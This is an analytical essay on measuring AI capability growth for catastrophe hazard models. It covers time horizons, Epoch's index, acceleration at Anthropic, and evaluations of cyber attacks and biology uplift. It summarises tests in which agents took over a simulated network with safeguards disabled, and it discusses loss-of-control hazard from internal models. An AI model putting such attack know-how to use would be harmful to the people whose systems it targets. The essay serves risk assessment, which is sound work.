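The reply also requires a given score to mean the same thing over time. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested the model. If new benchmarks put more weight on coding, a score of 160 may come to represent a different mix of abilities, with a different level of hazard.

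An analyst could in principle define one unit of capability as the amount that doubles the hazard rate. Each unit would then be equally important by definition, but the analyst would still need to know the unknown hazard rates to work out how many units AI gains each year.

A more practical version would build on Nguyen and Fithian, who point out that METR's method works with labels other than human time. Testers could label each task with the damage an attacker could do by completing it, then report the level of damage at which a model succeeds half the time. For this to work, the label would have to predict which tasks are hard for AI. I doubt damage would do this well, because some very harmful acts are easy, such as deleting the only copy of an unprotected database. Even a good damage score would leave out how many people try to cause harm and how well others defend against them.

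A reader commenting on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the forum copy of Lewis's essay, argues that a measure can be useful without a perfect scale, since even temperature scales are partly conventional. Engineers list the outcomes they care about and the quantities they can measure, build a model that links the two, and keep checking whether it works. Those checks can only be indirect for a catastrophe that has never happened.

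### Who catches up depends on the metric

The choice of unit also affects forecasts of who will have dangerous AI. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares a small developer whose training budget stays fixed with a leading developer whose budget grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The small developer's effective compute grows by a factor of *a* each year, and the leader's grows by a larger factor, *b*.

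The paper calls a metric "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero for any a and b above 1, and "mighty" if it does not. It considers metrics that change smoothly and never fall as compute rises. Any such metric with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. For example, a leading chess program and a program on a cheap phone both beat the human world champion nearly every time, so the phone has caught up on that measure, although the leading program would still beat the phone.

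A metric without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective compute. (The theorem also requires the growth to be well behaved.) If we ignore the starting amount of compute, the developers have b^t and a^t after t years. Taking logarithms gives t × log b and t × log a, and the gap between these keeps growing. Taking logarithms again gives log t + log(log b) and log t + log(log a), and the gap is constant. With a metric that grows any more slowly, the gap shrinks toward zero. Very few useful metrics grow this slowly. Raising compute from 10^13 to 10^26 FLOP increases log(log C) by only 0.69.

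The success rate on tasks of a fixed length has an upper limit of 100 percent, while the time horizon has no known limit. Fogelson and colleagues compare the two using the same underlying trend, in which the horizon of the leader doubles every seven months. The developers start level when GPT-4 appears in March 2023. After that, the effective compute of the small developer grows 3.8× a year and that of the leader 11.4×, so the small developer moves along the trend at about 55 percent of the speed. Their constants give these results:

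| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's time horizon | Small developer's time horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Small developer's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 minutes | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

The figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. By March 2026, METR had already measured a horizon of 12 hours, while this trend gives 3.5 hours for that date. In these figures, the gap in horizons grows from 42 minutes to about 14,000 hours, while the gap in success rates widens from 22 to 27 points and then shrinks to under 3. A reader would expect a few rich companies to pull away if they looked at the horizons, but would expect everyone to catch up if they looked at the success rates.

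Reporting the success rate slightly differently can reverse the conclusion. After ten years, the small developer's system fails on about 2.6 percent of one-hour tasks and the leader's on 0.026 percent, a difference of about a hundred times. Measured in "nines of reliability", where 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three, the leader's advantage keeps growing.

The relevant metric depends on how the harm would happen. Some harms might require only a fixed level of ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, and small developers can eventually reach that level too. But if an attacker has to outperform defenders who use the best available AI, a fixed level of ability soon stops being enough. Fogelson and colleagues also mention the number of targets an attacker can hit and the speed of an attack, neither of which has an obvious upper limit.

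The same caution applies to tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The rate of misbehaviour cannot fall below zero, so developers' rates may converge, but the harm from each incident could grow as models become more capable. If the rate halves every year while the harm per incident triples, expected harm grows by 50% a year.

A developer reaches a given level of ability on the same date whether ability is measured in hours, doublings of the horizon, or ECI points. In this example, the leader reaches a one-hour horizon 1.6 years before the small developer, a ten-hour horizon 3.2 years before, and a hundred-hour horizon 4.8 years before. An analyst estimating how many developers could cause a certain kind of harm therefore needs to know what level of ability the harm requires and when each developer will reach it, but not how much "more capable" one model is than another.

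The delays depend on how freely better methods spread. If secrecy halved the small developer's rate of algorithmic improvement, measured in doublings, while the leader kept its pace, the delay for a one-hour horizon would rise from 1.6 to 3.8 years.

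## Estimates of how fast capabilities are growing

How fast frontier AI capabilities grow affects how long a small developer stays behind and how soon any developer reaches a dangerous level. In 2026 several groups concluded that this growth had sped up, but estimates range from no speed-up to a factor of seven, depending on the measure.

### A break in the trend in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examines four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, one that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one it built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

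Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The others, which fell between these two, were a line with at most one bend, several smooth upward curves, and a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

Flexible curves can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted new data. It fitted the curve to the data up to a given date, measered its error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. The pair of lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast as the other. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

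Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. This is a bigger problem for a hazard model than for a six-month forecast, because a bent line and a hyperbola can be nearly identical for six months but differ widely after three years.

Progress may have accelerated without showing up in the WeirdML result, for two reasons. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes it easy to train models by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have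 sped up as much.

Lewis suggests that the bend may instead appear because newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones did, which would inflate recent gains. Agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the designers of both chose tasks that suited the models of the time.

Testers could tell the two explanations apart by running models from before and after 2024 on one unchanged set of tasks, with enough easy and hard ones that neither group's scores bunch at the top or bottom. The bend would still appear if the acceleration were real, but not if new benchmarks had created it. Analysts could also fit the index separately to the older and newer benchmarks and check whether both versions bend at the same time.

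Models released after 2024 without reasoning training would also help, because new benchmarks change the measuring scale for every model, whereas reasoning training improves only the models that receive it. The comparison would need benchmarks that do not specifically reward long reasoning, since Lewis suspects that a shift toward benchmarks that do reward it caused part of the bend. WeirdML comes closest to an unchanged set of tasks, and its straight line fits Lewis's account, but a year of early data is too little to settle the question.

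### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

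METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. A doubling time of seven months gives 3.3× a year, and one of 3.6 months gives 10×. Over two years, the horizon grows by a factor of 11 at the first rate and 102 at the second.

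If the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent a year and stays proportional to the time horizon, the probability of catastrophe within two years is 0.8 percent on the older trend and 4.3 percent on the newer one, about five times as high. If each doubling of the time horizon instead carries a fixed step hazard of 0.01, the probabilities are 3.4 and 6.4 percent, so the risk is nearly twice as high on the newer trend.

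Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. The frontier crossed that range between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 50. If ability had grown steadily, the horizon should have risen quickly through that range and more slowly afterwards. Instead, the doubling time became shorter. The uneven relationship between human time and difficulty for AI therefore can't explain the recent acceleration and may have hidden part of it.

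### How reliable the doubling time is

METR's time horizons are based on how long people take to complete tasks. Those times are uncertain because METR timed few people on each task and some attempts failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. For a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of 10 percent in either direction would put yearly growth between 8× and 13×.

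The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias, which might affect the doubling time.

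A larger problem is that the best models have repeatedly outgrown METR's tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results gave little evidence of where its ability ended. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

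The November update addresses part of this problem with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming more difficult. Longer tasks can distinguish between stronger models, but few people have time to attempt a task that takes weeks. METR therefore has to rely more on estimates of how long a person would need, which leaves the newest part of the trend with the weakest human data.

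The fast 3.6-month trend also applies mainly to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A program can check whether an attacker has broken into a network, so the trend may be a fair guide to that hazard, but it is a poorer guide to hazards that depend on choosing good research directions or long-term planning.

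Tasks from daily work give lower figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from the ECI with data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent success, the ECI-derived horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, horizons on real work would be about a year and a half behind those derived from benchmarks. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, so the lag may be growing.

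Some of this gap could come from the conversion, since few of METR's tasks are long enough to check the conversion at the top of the scale, but other evidence also suggests a gap. METR notes that its tasks are tidier than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

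### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

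The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that since October 2025 AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

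When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A hazard model that measured progress by training compute would therefore have missed it. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

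Outsiders cannot check this attribution. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. In Gan's model, that division determines how quickly safety knowledge grows, so the public learned something about how fast capabilities are growing but nothing new about the pace of safety research.

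*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of forum comments begun in 2024, offers a competing explanation. When reasoning models appeared that year, the slope of the industry's ECI frontier roughly doubled, but the change came from OpenAI's models. The slope for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later.

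This fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. If it were the full explanation, though, OpenAI should not have sped up again in 2026, and one measure suggests that it did. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses how well 13 OpenAI models, before any reasoning training, predict a fixed sample of the company's code. The measure is log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

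The sample of code never changed, so new benchmarks cannot explain the break. But the faster period covers less than a year, and the loss could have fallen because the training data resembled OpenAI's code more closely, without an equal gain elsewhere. The result concerns OpenAI, so it is only indirect evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation for Anthropic.

### One acceleration, several speed-ups

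Even if METR is right, "twice as fast" describes only the final result. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from that result to estimate how much AI contributed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 6×, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the combined growth is 30× a year. Doubling the pace of progress would mean growth of 30 × 30 = 900× a year. If compute still grows only 5×, efficiency must grow 180×, which is 2.9 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 times because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration AI caused.

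Better algorithms in turn depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute grows no faster than before, labour must grow by the square of the speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

The same events show no acceleration in training compute, a doubling in the growth rate of the capability index, and perhaps a tenfold gain in researchers' output. A hazard model that used the staff's factor of 12 as the speedup in capability growth would overstate the speed of that growth about sixfold.

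### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen steadily with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

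A month later, the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

The two statements can both be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help may be what keeps the index rising at its old rate, so a steady index is poor evidence that AI contributes little. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress either, since a company can deliver six points of improvement in one release or in three. Kavukcuoglu's remark is therefore poor evidence that the index has started to rise faster.

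It is harder to say whether Anthropic is accelerating while Google DeepMind is not. Each company uses its own index, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes another version of the ECI. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models suggests that differences in how companies train for and run benchmarks could explain part of the contrast. To settle the question, an outside tester would have to run all three companies' internal models on the same tasks.

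### A safety rule that depends on the number

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra paraphrases it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, overall capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

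In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

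Whether the observed pace of progress has reached 2 times the old rate depends on the measure. METR's interval for AECI includes values above and below 2. The estimate that includes all developers is well below 2, and OpenAI's log-perplexity figure is far above it. AI's share of the acceleration also matters. If AI caused 80 percent of an acceleration to 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times that rate.

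The baseline could also change the result. Anthropic's earlier pace is a low baseline if nostalgebraist is right that the company missed the 2024 speed-up. Anthropic's current progress would look much less dramatic if it were measured against OpenAI's pace after that speed-up.

The choice of units matters here, as it did not for relabelling, because the threshold compares speeds over two different stretches of progress. Suppose the time horizon keeps doubling every four months. If progress is measured in doublings, it stays at three a year and the rule never applies. But each year also adds eight times as many hours as the year before, so the speed in hours doubles every four months and the rule applies almost at once.

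An index in points avoids this absurdity, but the rule depends on a point meaning the same thing in 2024 and 2026, which Lewis disputes. If newer benchmarks inflate recent gains, 1.9 overstates the acceleration.

In an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, without waiting for better measurements. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not what it had observed from current ones. The word "expects" in the rule allowed this. That wording lets a company act before an uncertain estimate crosses the threshold, but it also leaves much of the decision to the company's own forecast, which outsiders cannot check.

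### Models that the public cannot use

Most of these measurements cover only released models. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after its release, sometimes well after, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable systems.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including internal models raises the estimated acceleration at Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, but Mowshowitz considers that argument untenable once internal models are included.

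dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump could still be part of the explanation. Allowing for both a jump and a change of slope gives a slope of 1.63 times the earlier one. Two of the internal models share dates with public models, probably because they are versions of the same systems, and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the current rate of about 29 points a year, that is three weeks of progress.

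The three-week gap is small, but it comes from comparing versions from the same date, so it leaves out any model that a company keeps internal for longer. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a three-month delay before release makes the best internal model's horizon 1.8 times as long as the best public model's, and a six-month delay makes it 3.2 times as long.

A constant delay before the public sees new capabilities lowers the measured level of the frontier but doesn't affect its measured growth rate. If the delay lengthens, growth looks slower too. For example, if the delay grows from one month to four over a year, the public sees only nine months of progress in that year, and a true doubling time of 3.6 months looks like 4.8 months.

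The error from dating capabilities by public release matters most for loss of control. A company's staff can run a model with access to code and computers long before customers get it, so state hazard starts to build up while only a weaker predecessor is public. For misuse by outsiders, the release date is usually the right one to use, unless someone steals the model first.

The table compares the main estimates. Rows that give growth as a multiple of an earlier rate do not show the absolute rate.

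| Measure | Growth rate | Period | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent time horizon, Kwa and colleagues | Doubles every 7 months (3.3× a year) | 2019 to early 2025 | Uneven difficulty of tasks with similar human times |
| 50 percent time horizon, METR's November update | Doubles every 3.6 months (10× a year) | Recent models, to November 2026 | Estimated human times for the longest tasks |
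| ECI, time horizon and mathematics index, Epoch AI | 2 to 3 times as fast for reasoning models as for others | 2023 to early 2026 | Changing benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and programming |
| WeirdML V2 index, Epoch AI | No acceleration | To early 2026 | About one year of data before reasoning models |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times the earlier rate (1.5 to 2.8) | Since October 2025, against March 2024 to October 2025 | Choice of analysis and benchmarks near their upper limit |
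| METR's estimate with all developers included | 1.4 times the earlier rate | Since October 2025 | Differences in how closely developers tune models to benchmarks |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | Steady | To October 2026 | An index specific to one company |
| Log-perplexity of OpenAI's models | Falls 7.1 times as fast as before | Since February 2026, against 2022 to early 2026 | A short period and a sample of one company's code |

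## Dangerous-capability evaluations and incident data

These growth rates describe general ability, mostly in programming and mathematics. Dangerous-capability evaluations are more directly related to catastrophe because they test harmful abilities, so an analyst doesn't have to guess how much of a model's general ability is dangerous.

General scores still help with forecasting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, thinks skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a rising general index is a warning that harmful abilities are likely to follow. But the index doesn't show which harmful acts have become possible, or how reliably a model can perform them.

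### A formula for misuse

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. For each kind they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success, which gives the expected damage per year. A model of catastrophe needs a probability instead, so the last factor becomes the chance that defences fail:

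hazard rate = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × chance that defences fail

"Success" here means that the attacker achieves the technical goal, such as taking control of a network. Defences fail if nobody contains the attack before it becomes a catastrophe. The values in this table are invented.

| Factor | Invented value | What evidence informs it |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 50 | Intelligence and police work, and the price of capable models |
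| Attempts per actor per year | 2 | The cost and duration of an attempt, which an evaluation can record |
| Chance of success | 2% | The success rate in a capability evaluation |
| Chance that defences fail | 0.1% | Exercises with active defenders, and past incidents |

The product is 0.002 a year, which gives a 0.2 percent probability of catastrophe within a year. If a new model raises the chance of success to 20 percent, the hazard rate rises to 0.02. At a 100 percent chance of success, the hazard rate is 0.1 and the yearly probability is 9.5 percent. If attacks also become so cheap that each actor makes 20 attempts a year, the hazard rate reaches 1 and the yearly probability reaches 63 percent. A test that measures only success rates would not detect this last tenfold increase in the hazard rate.

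Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors for one kind of attack at different benchmark scores. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Capability tests are least informative about the factors the experts disagreed about most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

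### The UK's hardest simulated network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of Zero Energy, a test in which an AI agent tries to take control of the research section of a fictional company's network. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, it contained no deliberate weakness for the agent to find, and it had stronger security controls, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building the test with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

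| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. For this network under these conditions, twelve successes in twelve runs put the success rate above 78 percent with 95 percent confidence, but do not establish that it is 100 percent.

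Several of the conditions helped the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance in public use because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. One of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons, the software lacked security updates from September onwards, and a setup error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended.

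AISI notes that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve the models' results. The effect of the network's small size is less clear. Real companies have old systems and careless users, which help an attacker, but most also rely on cloud-based security tools that this network lacked.

The test supports using a high chance of success in the formula for attacks on a fairly well-secured network without active defenders, but it provides almost no evidence about the chance that defences fail. The cost per run also matters because it affects how many attempts an attacker can afford. At the median cost, $100,000 pays for 233 runs of GPT-6 Astra or 595 of GPT-6.2 Astra.

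Constantin reports that OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability and that AISI thinks Zero Energy supports the rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Zero Energy is fairly direct evidence on the second criterion but much weaker evidence on the first, because it is a single simulated network and the first criterion concerns many real systems.

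### Why pass-or-fail results jump

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and its successor always did, but the underlying ability may not have jumped. AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts. A pass-or-fail score would count the seven unsuccessful attempts as zero, although they must have averaged about 18 steps.

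Suppose an attack requires 32 successful steps in a row, each with the same chance of success. Each new model gains one point on a capability index, and the logistic curve used for the ECI converts the index into the chance of completing a step. The last column assumes 100 attempts a year and a 0.1 percent chance that defences fail, as before.

| Capability index | Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the attack | Hazard rate per year |
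|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.004% | 0.0004% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 3 | 95% | 21% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 98% | 56% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 81% | 8.1% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 92% | 9.2% |

A tester who gave each model ten attempts would probably record no successes for the first two models and five or six for the fourth, while the index rises steadily throughout.

Extrapolating the hazard rate can underestimate or overestimate it. After two models with no successes, an analyst might project a hazard of zero. An analyst who knew the true hazard rates of the first two models would see a 390-fold rise, and extending it for two more models would give a hazard rate of 260 a year instead of 0.056. Extrapolating the chance of completing each step, then using those chances to calculate the chance of completing the whole attack, is safer.

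In real attacks, some steps are harder than others and an agent can often try again. But graded tests do show a less abrupt change between the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares them on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest, "elite" challenges. The same advance can look like a leap from nothing to complete success, a doubling, or no progress, depending on the difficulty of the test.

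### How fast cyber ability is growing

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using a success rate of 80 percent instead of the usual 50. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8× a year. By February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or 5.9× a year, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

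A separate estimate by Lyptus Research is a little slower. Using a 50 percent success rate and ten professional security experts, Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 (2.3× a year) and 5.7 months since 2024 (4.3× a year), as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Neither estimate covers the GPT-6 models, and Zero Energy is a single task, so it can't provide a new doubling time. The older test has also nearly reached its limit. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

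AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because without that limit the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit. The limit makes models from different dates comparable, which is useful for estimating growth, but the results understate what an attacker with a normal token budget could do. A hazard model that takes both its starting level and its growth rate from these results will start too low.

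AISI is responding to saturation by building harder tests, including networks with active defenders. These help measure current ability, but each new test breaks the data series analysts use to estimate the trend. Running a few older models on each new test would reconnect the series.

### Does AI help novices in a biology laboratory?

In biology, researchers have mainly asked how much a model helps a person, which they call uplift. Written tests suggest that uplift is large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code with or without access to language models. Access raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. On a virology test, the average score rose from 5 to 28 percent.

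*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether this help carries over to physical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

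Four people (5.2 percent) in the group with AI completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6 percent) in the group without it. Because the groups differed by only one person, the trial provides little evidence about small effects. The 95 percent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

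In a hazard model, the laboratory trial's 1.4-fold increase in the chance of success raises the hazard rate by 40 percent, while an estimate based on the written tests would raise it by closer to 250 percent. The laboratory figure is the better guide to how much those models helped novices, but it is less useful for predicting what newer models would do, partly because the trial has the same pass-or-fail problem as the cyber tests. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked but were no more likely to finish the whole sequence. If they keep improving at each step, completions could rise suddenly.

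Researchers disagree about what held the novices back. Some think they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by working in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates "real uplift", which makes a novice competent at a complex technical task, from uplift in knowledge alone. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, improvements in AI models' written answers will add little to the hazard.

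Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give another explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went through the participants' conversations from the trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on inexperience as protection in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. These arguments make it more likely that the effect will grow, but more accurate advice does not show that novices would do better in the lab. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much of a barrier inexperience still is.

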